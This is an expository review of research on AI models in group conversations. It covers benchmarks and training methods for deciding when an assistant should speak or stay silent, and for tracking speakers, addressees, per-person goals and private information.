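Many messages in a shared channel need no reply from the assistant. If Ben tells Ana that he has restarted the server, the assistant should probably stay silent. One-to-one data gives it almost no practice at this, since even a refusal there is a reply. Some models learn to decline questions they can't answer reliably, but Nama and colleagues point out that staying silent in a group is a different skill. An assistant that knows the answer may still do better to stay silent because a colleague is about to give it or the discussion has moved on.

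Researchers usually treat this as a yes-or-no decision that comes up again and again. After the message $u_t$, the model receives the conversation so far, $C_t = (u_1, \dots, u_t)$, and chooses

$$d_t \in \{\text{speak}, \text{silent}\}.$$

The assistant has to decide whether to speak after each message in a text chat, or at each pause in a meeting. It has to work out what to say only if it decides to speak. The model can learn to make this decision like any other classification, provided that someone can supply the right answers.

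### Learning from who spoke next

In *Speak or Stay Silent*, Bhagtani and colleagues used human conversations from meetings, *Friends* scripts and earnings calls. At every break in a conversation, they labeled each listener "speak" if that person spoke next and "silent" if they didn't. They removed fillers such as "uh-huh" and sorted the 120,160 labeled points into four categories. The table also shows how often human annotators, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without special training, and a small fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model matched the labels on *Friends*.

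| Situation of the listener | Label | Decision points | People | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone addresses them directly | Speak | 24,307 | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| Nobody addresses them, but they are active in the exchange | Speak | 35,089 | 79% | 81% | 63% |
| They are a bystander | Silent | 22,207 | 78% | 87% | 87% |
| Others refer to them without expecting a response | Silent | 38,557 | 28% | 34% | 69% |

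The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of "speak" points and the percentage of "silent" points that the model gets right. A model that always speaks scores 50 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the eight models tested without training for the task, scoring 64.45 percent on the earnings calls and about 61 percent on the other two sources. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored between 55 and 59 percent, and the six open models stayed near 50 or below. Most models spoke too much. In the meetings, Qwen3-8B spoke 91 percent of the time when someone addressed it, but it recognized only 6 percent of the cases in which others merely referred to it. Giving the models their instructions twice changed the scores by at most three points. Stronger models have come out since the study appeared in March 2026, so these scores may understate what models can now do without training for the task.

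Fine-tuning substantially improved five of the six open models. Bhagtani and colleagues report Mistral 7B's 23-point rise on the meetings, from 49 to 72 percent, as the largest gain, but their results show a larger one for Qwen3-4B on the earnings calls, from 43 to 69 percent. The models improved mostly by learning to stay quiet, and some became too quiet. At moments in the meetings when an active participant spoke uninvited, Mistral joined in 83 percent of the time before training but only 59 percent after. The sixth model, gpt-oss-20b, which reasons at length before it answers, did not improve as much. Bhagtani and colleagues think it learned the format of the answers without changing how it reasoned about them.

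A single model trained on all three sources averaged 72 percent when tested on those same sources. This is useful for anyone who wants one assistant for several settings, but it's unclear how the model would do in a team channel.

The human annotators did worse than the trained models. Three people judged 360 points from *Friends* and averaged 63.75 percent, while the best fine-tuned model reached 72.5 percent on that source. The annotators also disagreed with one another. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.492, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

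### What the labels measure

The 8-billion-parameter model has probably learned the habits of the sitcom scripts, such as how often a character who has just been mentioned gets the next line, rather than come to understand the conversation better than people do. The annotators judged whether a reply would be natural, and they said "speak" 72 percent of the time in the last category of the table.

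Several people can have good reason to speak at the same moment, but only one of them goes first. The benchmark then labels the others "silent", even if any of them could have spoken without bothering anyone. In one of its examples, Chandler says "Get there faster Joey!" and Joey gasps. Joey is labeled "silent" because Chandler also has the next line. The example is also categorized as "referenced but not addressed", although Chandler was plainly talking to Joey.

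Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, tested how far the words of a conversation determine who speaks next. They used group chats in which 95 percent of the messages were open to everyone. GPT-4o named the next speaker correctly 70 percent of the time when a message was directed at one person, but only 12 percent of the time when it was open to all, about the same as a random guess. Fine-tuning an older model, GPT-3.5, raised its score on open messages only to 16 percent. When the researchers let that model answer "anyone" for open messages, its overall accuracy rose from 27 to 81 percent. A model can therefore learn to recognize when anyone may speak, but who does so depends largely on what people are thinking, which the transcript doesn't contain.

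The labels also teach the model to act like a human member of the group rather than an assistant. If Ana asks whether the fix works and Ben, who has run the tests, answers, a model playing Ben learns to answer too, even though it would be guessing. Conversely, if nobody in a meeting corrects a wrong date because nobody noticed it, every listener gets the label "silent", even though an assistant could usefully correct it.

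Researchers who study facilitators, the people who keep a discussion on course, disagree about how to label the moments when a facilitator should step in. Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, found three definitions in earlier work. The first is when the discussion would otherwise escalate, but this misses every case in which a good intervention prevented the trouble. The second is when a professional would have stepped in, but this counts everything a professional says, including "Thank you Joe". The third is when observers agree that stepping in is necessary, but they may not agree.

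Whether a model talks too much depends partly on who wrote the labels. In one survey, experts in computational social science read six-comment excerpts from group discussions and rated whether they called for a facilitator. The experts were cautious and often disagreed, while six open language models rated intervention as needed much more often. Shen and colleagues found the reverse in their relabeled private chats, but they used different models and annotation rules that favored speaking.

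Labels written for an assistant suit the purpose better. The annotation instructions in *ProACT* (2026) allow an intervention only if the group has an unresolved problem, such as a forgotten constraint or a conflict, and a short message would probably help. The assistant should stay silent when people are making progress, when someone has already asked the necessary question, or when the evidence is weak. *Jarvis* (2026), which studies an assistant that speaks up in meetings, avoids some of the subjectivity by planting known facts and predictable gaps in documents. Researchers can then check whether the assistant noticed a gap and how late it was. This works for missing facts, but it helps less in deciding whether the assistant should speak when Ana and Ben are arguing about the length of the note.

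### Teaching silence with a token

A language model always outputs something, so it needs a symbol for saying nothing. In *DiscussLLM*, Patel, Melvin and colleagues (2025) used the greater-than sign as a silence token. When the model produces it, the software posts nothing and waits for the next message.

Patel and colleagues had a small Llama model write about 88,000 training examples, starting from questions on Yahoo Answers. In each discussion, somebody says something that gives the assistant a reason to contribute, and it speaks exactly once, to correct a fact, define a concept, provide data, identify a source, or bring several views together. Before training, Llama 3 8B stayed silent on 82 percent of the turns where it should have, and afterwards on 97 percent. A much smaller classifier, which calls the large model only when there is something to say, reached 93 percent and took a fifth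 of the time per turn. However, they counted only the turns on which silence was correct, so a model that never spoke would have scored 100 percent.

When2Speak, which Nama and colleagues released in May 2026, uses the same token and the same five kinds of contribution, but also measures missed opportunities. The researchers built it in four stages:

1. They cleaned the Yahoo Answers data and kept 16,000 questions with their best answers.
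2. GPT-4o-mini described a group that might discuss each question and chose the kind of contribution the assistant should make.
3. GPT-4-turbo wrote a discussion of at least 20 exchanges among two to six people, in one of six styles and five tones. The instructions called for one to three contributions by the assistant and a silence token wherever it had nothing meaningful to add. They also fixed how people would react to it, for instance by asking a follow-up question or ignoring it.
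4. The researchers cut the discussions into training examples, each with up to eight messages of context and the assistant's decision.

In one version of the data, a less-than sign replaces whatever the assistant said, so the model only has to choose between two symbols. In the other version, the model also has to write the contribution. Only 14 percent of the assistant's contributions follow a direct request, and the assistant says nothing in 453 conversations.

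Nama and colleagues measure two kinds of error. Let $TP$ be the number of times the model correctly speaks, $TN$ the number of times it is correctly silent, $FP$ the number of times it speaks when it shouldn't, and $FN$ the number of times it is silent when it should speak. Then

$$\text{false interruption rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}, \qquad \text{missed intervention rate} = \frac{FN}{FN + TP}.$$

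The first rate is how often the model speaks on turns that call for silence, and the second is how often it stays silent on turns that call for speech. Their denominators differ greatly because silence is right on 87 percent of the test turns. The last two columns below apply the rates to 1,000 turns in that proportion, of which 870 call for silence and 130 for speech.

| Llama 3.1 8B | False interruption rate | Missed intervention rate | Interruptions per 1,000 turns | Misses per 1,000 turns |
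|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without training | 0.731 | 0.128 | 636 | 17 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.044 | 0.521 | 38 | 68 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.227 | 0.186 | 197 | 24 |

Before fine-tuning, the model interrupted constantly. Fine-tuning almost stopped the interruptions, but the model then missed more than half of its opportunities to help. A larger model, a fine-tuned Llama with 70 billion parameters, did little better and missed 49 percent. The data with full replies was harder to learn from, and the 8-billion-parameter model missed 77 percent of its opportunities when it also had to write the reply.

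Reinforcement learning recovers most of the missed opportunities, but it also makes the model interrupt far more often. The model makes about 44 more useful contributions and 159 more interruptions per 1,000 turns than the fine-tuned model. The share of contributions that were wanted falls from roughly 62 percent to 35 percent. Nama and colleagues had set a limit of 0.10 for the false interruption rate of a model fit for use, and the final model is well above it.

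The paper also reports macro F1, which combines precision (how often the model is right when it chooses an option) with recall (how often it chooses an option when that option is right) and averages the result for speaking and silence. The text gives a drop of 0.036, but the main table shows a drop from 0.740 to 0.673, or 0.067. The larger figure is the better estimate because it is the average of three training runs, while the smaller one matches a single run listed in the appendix.

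### What the reward did

For the reinforcement learning stage, the model makes eight attempts at each example, and the training method compares each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{timing}} + R_{\text{type}} - \lambda R_{\text{necessity}}.$$

The first term of the reward is +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. The second adds 0.1 for speaking up to two turns early and subtracts 0.1 if the timing is far off. The third adds 0.3 if the model speaks at a suitable moment and another model classifies its contribution as the right kind. The last term subtracts $\lambda$ for every false interruption, which makes the reward asymmetric. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an unnecessary interruption lowers the reward by 1.5, compared with 1 for a missed opportunity.

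Nama and colleagues credit this asymmetry with making the model more likely to speak, but the extra penalty is for speaking, so it should have the opposite effect. Their own tests suggest that the improvement came from the first term, which treats both errors alike. In a run with only this term, the missed intervention rate fell to 0.201. A run with the full reward and the same random seed ended at 0.246.

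The balanced training batches probably did more. A random batch of 32 examples would contain about 28 that call for silence and four that call for speech. Nama and colleagues found that a model trained on such batches quickly became silent on every example. It could not recover, because the method learns from differences in reward among eight attempts at the same example, and eight silent attempts all earn the same reward. They therefore made half of each batch examples that call for speech. This kept the model from going silent, but it also trained the model as if an assistant should speak half the time, and they list that mismatch among the reasons for the many interruptions. They suggest correcting it after training by requiring a higher probability before the model speaks.

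### Voice agents and the missing speaker labels

A voice assistant in a meeting has to work out from the sound who is speaking, whereas in a text channel the software knows who wrote each message. *MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve voice agents in this situation. Its 927 tasks used recordings of three synthetic voices, with the agent being tested as the fourth participant.

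Some tasks test comprehension. Others end with someone asking the assistant by name to settle a dispute, and most of the agents noticed this request almost every time. The hardest tasks use a game with two teams, each with a leader and a follower. When a leader says a word or number, the other team's follower must respond. The assistant is one of the followers, so it should speak in about half of the recordings and let the other follower respond in the rest.

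All twelve agents scored between 46 and 53 percent at choosing when to speak in the game, where guessing gives 50 percent. Three had the same score, 52.73 percent, perhaps because they spoke every time. In the tasks that call the assistant by name, speaking is always correct, so an agent that always speaks can score as high as an attentive one.

Shih and colleagues then looked for the cause. In a version of the game with one human player and the assistant, GPT-Realtime rose from 48 to 76 percent and Gemini 2.5 Live from 48 to 68, so the agents could manage the rules. Five agents' timing stayed near chance even when they were told there might be several speakers. When the voices sounded more alike, the fast agent that was best at comprehension fell from 40 to 4 percent on comprehension tasks, and its timing stayed around chance.

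The clearest evidence comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a text model given a perfect transcript of the game. It chose correctly 49 percent of the time without speaker labels and 98 percent of the time with labels that only distinguished Speaker 1, Speaker 2 and Speaker 3. The low score is partly by design, because the researchers kept only dialogues in which the words alone don't reveal the speakers. But the 98 percent result shows that a model can follow strict rules about turns once it knows who is talking.

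That is somewhat encouraging for text channels. The game's rules always determine whose turn it is, but no such rule tells an assistant whether to join Ana and Ben's discussion. The recordings are also easier than a real meeting because nobody talks over anyone else, whereas in the AMI meetings, speech overlapped about a quarter of the time.

### Assigned roles and a score for motivation

Some of the disagreement over labels disappears if the assistant has a defined role. *Adaptive Turn-Taking for Real-time Multi-Party Voice Agents* (Mitra, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeratorLM, which receives a description of its role along with the audio and a transcript with speakers' names. Every few seconds or less, it either writes a reply or outputs nothing. The researchers trained it on about 75,000 synthetic conversations with 125 roles, such as a confident chief executive or a literature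 student who prefers listening.

On new synthetic conversations, a model trained without role descriptions made 40 percent of its contributions at the right time and caught 48 percent of the moments when it should have spoken. A model trained on the same conversations with role descriptions reached 71 and 57 percent. A version that also wrote out its reasoning reached 79 and 82 percent. It interrupted at 3 percent of the points where it should have been quiet, compared with 14 percent for the model without roles.

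The ranking was the same on recordings of real meetings. Those meetings had no assistant, though, so the researchers picked the participant who behaved most like one and generated a role description for that person afterwards. The description may have revealed how talkative the person was.

In one demonstration, the model received the same short conversation with two versions of its role. Both were 46-year-old American news anchors, one "crisp, authoritative" and the other "composed, non-intrusive". The first spoke up to structure the discussion, and the second waited. Both decisions can be right, because the right decision depends on the role. For the team channel, someone would have to decide whether the assistant is a project manager who chases deadlines or a clerk who speaks when asked, and Ana and Ben might disagree.

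Liu and colleagues gave their system, Inner Thoughts, an adjustable threshold instead of a role. To design the system, they asked 24 people to chat in groups of three and then explain, message by message, why they had spoken or held back. People mentioned relevance most often. They also wanted to fill gaps in what others knew, avoid repetition, and leave room for quieter members.

The system drafts several possible thoughts after each message, or after ten seconds of silence. A language model rates how strong the reasons are for expressing each thought, from 1 to 5. The system multiplies this rating by $1.02^{n}$, where $n$ is the number of steps since the assistant last spoke, so a thought rated 3.4 rises to about 4.1 if the assistant hasn't spoken for ten steps. If anyone may speak next, the assistant speaks when its best thought passes a threshold. If someone else is due to answer, the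 thought must pass a separate threshold for interrupting.

In simulated chats among AI characters, evaluators preferred this system 82 percent of the time to one that predicted the next speaker. The bonus for having been quiet makes sense for a sociable chat partner, which is what Liu and colleagues had in mind. It seems out of place in a work channel, where an assistant that has had nothing to add for an hour doesn't need to make up for its silence.

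People can also draw conclusions from silence. *Beyond What to Say* (Tanaka, Uchiyama and colleagues, 2026) adapted Inner Thoughts to Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden opponents and may suspect anyone who says too little. A team channel is friendlier, but if Ana asks whether there is any reason not to send the note and the assistant doesn't mention Cy's phone call, she may conclude that there is no reason not to.

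### Whose tolerance for interruption counts?

Liu and colleagues had twelve people chat in pairs on Slack with three versions of their system. Six preferred the moderately active version, four preferred the one that talked constantly, and two preferred the one that spoke only when it had a strong reason. Seven called that last version the worst. These were casual chats about hobbies and travel. People at work may want a quieter assistant, but there is little reason to expect them to agree on how quiet it should be.

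A reward has to settle the matter somehow. Suppose the model estimates a probability $p$ that a contribution is warranted. If a false interruption costs $c_F$ and a missed opportunity costs $c_M$, speaking has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}.$$

Suppose Ana considers a missed warning twice as bad as an interruption, so she wants the assistant to speak whenever $p$ is above one third. Ben is debugging and considers an interruption three times as bad as a missed warning, so his threshold is three quarters. At $p = 0.5$, Ana wants the message and Ben doesn't, even if they agree on how likely it is to be useful.

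When2Speak uses the same $\lambda$ for everyone. Leaving aside the small bonuses, wrongly speaking earns $2 + \lambda$ less reward than staying silent, and wrongly staying silent earns 2 less than speaking. The threshold is therefore $(2 + \lambda)/(4 + \lambda)$. Nama and colleagues tried $\lambda$ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, which raise the threshold only from 53 to 60 percent. This may be why the false interruption rate hardly changed, at 0.195, 0.227 and 0.214. Even a reward meant only for Ben would need $\lambda = 4$ to match his tolerance.

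The labels also contain a judgment about how much a group will tolerate. The When2Speak instructions told GPT-4-turbo to have the assistant contribute one to three times in a conversation, so the data can't be used to learn how often a real group would want to hear from it. Other designers write their preference into the prompt. The facilitator in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) has instructions to speak rarely, wait for at least a few messages between contributions, and stay silent if unsure. The right amount may also change during a conversation. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes a facilitator that learns written rules for when to speak, such as waiting 60 to 90 seconds after a difficult ethical question but correcting a structural error at once.

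Combining Ana's and Ben's tolerances into one number is an aggregation problem, like combining their ratings of a draft. But unlike a shared draft, an interruption doesn't always have to go to everyone. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a model checks the group chat every ten seconds and scores possible interventions. If the best one passes a threshold, a second model writes the message, which goes to the whole group in one version of the experiment and privately to one participant in another. An assistant built this way could remind Ana about the phone call without disturbing Ben, but Ben and Cy wouldn't know she had been reminded.

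## Can an assistant keep track of who is speaking, to whom, and what each person wants?

An assistant that has decided to speak needs to know whom it is answering and what that person wants. Suppose a customer note is due today, and Ben posts, "Cy says the call to the customer has to come first." Ana replies, "Can you get it done by three?" Cy adds, "I'll try, but keep the note short this time."

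These messages involve three tasks. The first is speaker attribution. The software labels the first message as Ben's, but the wish in it is Cy's. The second is addressee recognition, which means working out whom a message is for. Ana's "you" could mean the assistant, which is writing the note, or Cy, who is making the call, and only Cy's answer makes clear which. The third is keeping a separate record of what each person wants. Ana now wants something finished by three, Cy wants the call first and a short note, and Ben still wants the full explanation he asked for earlier. An assistant that kept one list for the whole channel might drop Ben's wish because Cy's came later.

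### A second person joins a booking conversation

*Multi-party Goal Tracking with LLMs* (Addlesee, Lemon and colleagues, 2023) studied how well models track what each person wants, using 29 recorded conversations between hospital patients, their companions and a social robot. People answered each other's requests and stated goals on each other's behalf, as Ben did for Cy. Neither happens when one person talks to a machine. GPT-3.5 tracked the goals better than two smaller models, but the researchers concluded that such conversations were still hard for the best models of the time.

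*Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, on dialogue state tracking, in which a model fills in a booking form as the conversation goes on, with slots such as the hotel's name or the train's departure time. The researchers took 1,000 conversations between one user and a booking agent from MultiWOZ, a standard collection, and had GPT-4o write remarks for a second user, a friend of the first. The friend could comment, ask the agent something or make a promise, but could not change what the first user had requested. GPT-4o also checked each remark, and the researchers left out a remark if three attempts at it failed.

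The correct form was therefore meant to be the same with and without the friend. The score is joint goal accuracy, the percentage of turns in which every slot is correct.

| Model | One user | With a second user | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 58.8% | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 57.8% | 54.3% | −3.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 42.2% | −1.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.3% | 32.9% | −2.3 |
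| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0% | 26.9% | −1.1 |

In one conversation, the first user asked about a hotel called Warkworth House, and the friend said she was curious about its history. The model then left the hotel's name blank, although it had filled it in correctly when the first user was alone. In another, the first user asked for Mediterranean food, and the friend suggested exploring the center of town. The model recorded that the first user didn't care about the area, although nobody had said so.

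Three evaluators found that the friend's remarks had shifted the meaning of a slot in about 5 percent of the conversations they checked. These shifts probably don't explain the drop, because GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on 100 conversations without such problems. A bigger weakness is that Song and colleagues did not test what happens when the first user makes the same extra remarks, since longer, chattier input might distract a model whoever it comes from. GPT-4o's accuracy at copying values the user had stated also fell by about 41 points, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of only 3.5 points in its joint goal accuracy.

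The five models are old by now, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. But the test was also easier than Ana and Ben's case, because the friend never wanted anything different, so a model could succeed without keeping two records. Ana and Ben want notes of different lengths, so their assistant has to keep track of what each of them wants.

### Remembering what each member said

A shared assistant also has to remember requests from weeks ago. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *GroupMemBench*, describe the task as producing an answer

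$$a = f(q, u, M),$$

where $q$ is the question, $u$ is the person asking and $M$ is the assistant's memory of the conversation. With a single user, $u$ never changes, and developers can leave it out. In a group, "What did I say about the deadline?" has a different answer for Ana than for Cy.

The benchmark contains about 120,000 synthetic workplace messages from technology, healthcare, manufacturing and finance. For each message, a program chose the author, the recipients and the thread, and GPT-5 then wrote the text to suit the author's role. About a quarter of the replies dispute an earlier point, and some decisions are later reversed. Each of the 715 questions comes from a particular member of the group.

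The researchers tested five memory systems, which extract or rewrite information from a conversation and store it for later. They also tested BM25, a decades-old keyword search method that finds messages sharing words with the question. GPT-5 wrote the final answer in every case. The last column gives the best score among the five memory systems for each type of question.

| Type of question | What the system has to do | BM25 | Best memory system |
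|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | Connect facts from distant messages | 40.1% | 42.3% |
| Knowledge update | Follow a decision that changed | 25.2% | 27.1% |
| Term ambiguity | Understand a word as the asker uses it | 14.2% | 37.7% |
| User-implicit | Work out whom "I" and "my" refer to | 40.8% | 46.9% |
| Temporal | Work out dates and order | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| Abstention | Recognize that nobody mentioned the answer | 78.0% | 82.6% |
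| All questions | | 43.2% | 46.0% |

BM25 beat four of the five memory systems overall. Yang, Lai and colleagues attribute this to designs made for a single user. Such systems typically use a person's ID only to separate users' data, and they resolve conflicting statements by overwriting the older one. That makes sense when one person changes their mind. But if Ana asks for half a page and Ben then asks for two pages, overwriting deletes a request that Ana still stands by. One system, Mem0, instead kept outdated decisions next to the new ones, and it answered under 5 percent of the knowledge-update questions correctly.

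Most errors occurred because the system never retrieved the message containing the answer. This happened on 41 to 79 percent of questions, depending on the system, while systems retrieved the right message but still answered wrongly on 7 to 24 percent. Questions involving ambiguous terms were the exception, since accuracy on them mostly stayed below 40 percent even when the system had found the right message. For example, "token" means a piece of text to a language researcher and a login credential to a security engineer.

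The researchers kept a question only if a baseline search system had failed to answer it, so the low scores don't measure how often assistants fail in ordinary use. The memory systems used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, to process the messages, and may have lost some information because that model was weak rather than because they were designed for one user. The user-implicit result is especially uncertain because the published percentages imply that there were only 49 such questions, each worth about two percentage points. Without a one-to-one version of the same questions, the benchmark also can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the group.

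### Telling voices apart

*VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether voice assistants can tell people apart. One person tells the assistant something private, and later either that person or someone else asks about it. This is a useful test of speaker attribution because the right response depends on who is asking.

The benchmark has 7,107 synthetic recordings in English and Chinese, arranged in three tiers. In the first, the speaker orders the assistant to tell no one, so the assistant should refuse everybody and can ignore the voice. In the second, the speaker says something like "let's keep this between us", and only that person should get an answer. In the third, the speaker gives no instruction, and the assistant has to recognize that a remark about medical results, for example, is private. These are the English results for the two tiers in which the voice matters:

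| Model | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 48.3% | 50.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 49.9% | 48.4% |
| Kimi-Audio | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.1% | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% | 66.3% |
| Kimi-Audio after fine-tuning on such dialogues | 83.9% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, given text with speaker labels | 88.4% | 85.2% |

The three open models did no better than guessing. In a control test, where one speaker stated a harmless fact and another asked about it, they answered correctly 89 to 97 percent of the time. Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that the models can follow a conversation between several speakers and fail specifically when they have to consider who is speaking and what is private. The control test doesn't establish the first half of that conclusion, because a model could answer every question without noticing that the voice had changed. It shows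 only that the models can carry a fact from one turn to the next.

A second experiment directly tested the effect of changing speakers. In half of its two-turn dialogues, the same person spoke both times, and in the other half the speaker changed. If the change made no difference, each half should contain about 50 percent of a model's errors. For three open models, the half where the speaker changed contained between 58.7 and 60.6 percent of the errors, roughly one and a half times as many as the other half. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it contained 50.9 percent. The researchers suggest that the open models' bias comes from training mostly on single speakers.

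Eighteen volunteers also read some of the scripts aloud for recordings. The open models again scored near 50 percent in the second and third tiers, so the synthetic voices probably did not cause the earlier results.

### Working out whom a message is for

Addressee recognition is the hardest of the three tasks to judge, because people often don't say whom they mean. Penzo, Sajedinia and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs suffer from Multi-Party Hangover?*, tested an early open model, Llama 2 13B, on 15-message conversations from the Ubuntu chat rooms. They told the model who would write the next message and asked whom it would be for. The model did worst with only the text of the conversation and best when it also had a list of who had written to whom. The list alone worked about as well as the list and text together.

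The advantage came mainly from cases where the next writer had dealt with only one or two people so far, because the list was then almost enough to determine the answer. Accuracy fell as the writer's number of contacts rose, and with more than two, the list alone was no better than the other inputs. Reply links are therefore worth keeping in a team channel, but they will help least with someone like Ana, who talks to everybody.

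In *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue* (Inoue, Lala and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o could identify who explicit questions were addressed to in three-person Japanese conversations. In less explicit cases, it sometimes answered that a remark meant for one person was for nobody in particular. Mori and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error in *Analysing Next Speaker Prediction in Multi-Party Conversation Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, where models tended to name a single next speaker even when several people could have gone next. Telling the models the rules of turn-taking reduced this bias.

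*BEARING* (Lobandi, Chileshe and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. Its system uses several microphones to locate each voice and marks that spot on the video. Across 9,498 utterances from AMI meetings and smart-glasses recordings, the mark raised a model's accuracy at naming the speaker from 54 to 74 percent, but raised its accuracy at naming the addressee by only about two points. A transcript alone was as good as the video for naming the addressee.

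Lobandi and colleagues then trained a smaller model by reinforcement learning, with rewards that did not directly score the addressee. The resulting models labeled the addressee as "group" for 93 to 100 percent of utterances. According to the researchers, the model already had this tendency, and the speaker reward did not correct it. The result therefore does not show that training on speakers harms addressee recognition.

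They next added a reward for the addressee. A separate classifier estimates the probability $p(\alpha)$ that the addressee is $\alpha$, given evidence such as gaze and wording, and $q(\alpha)$ is its average estimate for that answer over all the training utterances. The reward is

$$R(\alpha) = \log p(\alpha) - 0.6 \log q(\alpha),$$

limited to values between −2 and 2. The second term makes a common answer less profitable. Suppose the classifier gives "group" a probability of 0.6 for one utterance, which is also its average, and gives Ben 0.3, when his average is 0.1. "Group" then earns about −0.20 and Ben earns about 0.18, so the model learns to consider Ben even though "group" is still more likely.

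With one training method, this reward lowered the share of "group" answers to between 55 and 58 percent, compared with 98 percent for a model that graded its own answers. Macro-F1, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, was 23.6 points higher. Plain accuracy was only 3.3 points higher, with an uncertainty range that includes zero, so the reward did not make the model much better at finding the addressee.

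### Is one-to-one data the cause?

Researchers often attribute these failures to training on one-to-one data, but none of the studies here quite tests this directly. A direct test would train one copy of a model on two-person conversations and another on the same amount of group conversation, with the same topics and format, and compare the results.

*MultiTalk* (2026) comes close to testing this for speech. It trained Moshi, an open model that can listen and talk at the same time, on 54,400 hours of synthetic English and Chinese speech to produce a model for two-party conversation, and then on 3,200 hours of synthetic group conversation. In the test, the model played a named participant in real recorded conversations, most of them meetings, and another language model graded what it said. The multi-party score, which covers abilities such as tracking speakers and handling disagreement, rose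 from 2.41 to 8.56. The people in the recordings scored 64.18.

That rise overstates the effect of group data because the first stage also taught the model Chinese. Its overall score on Chinese conversations went from 0.36 to 16.27, but on English ones only from 7.82 to 10.87. A better comparison keeps the first stage fixed and varies how much of the group data the model gets in the second:

| Share of the group data used | Overall score |
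|---|---|
| 0% | 7.95 |
| 25% | 10.39 |
| 50% | 11.78 |
| 75% | 12.77 |
| 100% | 13.15 |

The kind of group conversation also mattered. With 800 hours of training, the model scored 10.39 on a random selection of conversations, 9.55 on the shortest ones, and 8.30 on those with exactly three speakers. It scored 7.95 with no group data, so adding a third speaker did little, and variety in group size seems to have been important.

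These comparisons support the claim that training data limits what a model can do in a group. But no version of the model was trained on 800 more hours of two-person conversation instead, so some of the gain may come from extra training of any kind. The group data also included instructions about the situation, much like the character descriptions in the test, which may have helped. Practice at playing a character probably doesn't explain the whole gain, though, since another version of Moshi trained to follow such descriptions scored only 2.52 overall.

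The trained model was still far behind people at the skills the team channel would need most. It scored 14.56 for tracking speakers, compared with 82.45 for the people in the recordings, and 0.96 for handling disagreement, compared with 40.62.

For text, the evidence that training on group dialogue helps is mixed. Wang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Party Supervised Fine-tuning of Language Models for Multi-Party Dialogue Generation*, describe MuPaS, a method for fine-tuning a model on group dialogue so that it can take part in one. They report better predictions of who speaks next and higher ratings for the model's messages. The earlier MultiLIGHT experiments also found that group data helped. But Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Generalize to Multi-Party dialog?*, found that fine-tuning brought only marginal improvement with podcast conversations in several languages. All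 three studies concern writing a plausible next message, which a model could get better at without learning to keep one person's wishes separate from another's.

One rival explanation is that the conversation itself often doesn't make the answer clear. *BEARING* supports this for addressees. When a remark is known to be for one person, a simple rule based on turn-taking and attention picks the right person 79 percent of the time. Deciding whether a remark is for one person or for everyone is harder. Predictions based on wording, turn-taking and even gaze labeled by people were right only 56 to 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Speakers looked at the person they were addressing less than half the time. Every method that Lobandi and colleagues tried had an accuracy of around 50 to 60 percent for addressees, which suggests that more group data of the same kind wouldn't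 help much. However, inconsistent labels could also limit accuracy to about that level.

Another explanation is that the model doesn't receive, or can't use, the cues that people rely on. *VoxPrivacy* has strong evidence for this, although it attributes the gap between the best audio model and the text model in the third tier to a lack of common sense rather than to voice processing. But the text model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, also took the audio test, and it scored 55.5 percent from audio and 85.2 percent from text with speaker labels. Its common sense and training were the same in both cases, so the 30-point difference must come from what it could get out of the sound. Speaker labels also removed almost all the errors in the game experiments with voice agents described earlier.

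Training can still help a model use those cues. Kimi-Audio went from guessing to 84 percent in the second tier after fine-tuning on dialogues made in nearly the same way as the test, and it reached 88 percent on the volunteers' recordings. The right data can therefore teach a model to connect a voice with a rule. But the training dialogues were about keeping secrets, so it's unclear whether ordinary group conversation would teach the same thing.

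The third rival explanation is the chat template, which usually puts everyone under a single user role. *MultiTalk* has a spoken equivalent. Moshi has one channel for its own voice and one for the user's, and *MultiTalk* mixed everyone else into the user channel. The model improved anyway, so the format can't be the only obstacle, but it may help explain why the model still performed far worse than people.

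Missing or unused cues account for many of the errors in telling voices apart, and ambiguity accounts for much of the trouble identifying addressees. Neither explains why a model forgot Warkworth House when each message was labeled with the user who wrote it. One-to-one data is a plausible cause there, but so are the template and distraction. The effects of the data and the template are hard to separate because a model trained on one-to-one conversations learns the single-user template from the same examples. Researchers could separate them by training one model on group conversations with a role for each person and another on the same conversations with everyone under the user role.

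### Whether museum visitors noticed

Müller, Jeschke and Richert (2025), in *Are We Generalizing from the Exception?*, tested one small adaptation for groups at a museum in Bonn. German has different words for "you" for one person and for several. Voice assistants often use the singular with everyone, which can leave out the rest of a family. In their studies, a camera detected groups, and the assistant switched to the plural for some of them. The assistant was a robot in one study, with 113 visitors, and an on-screen character in another, with 75.

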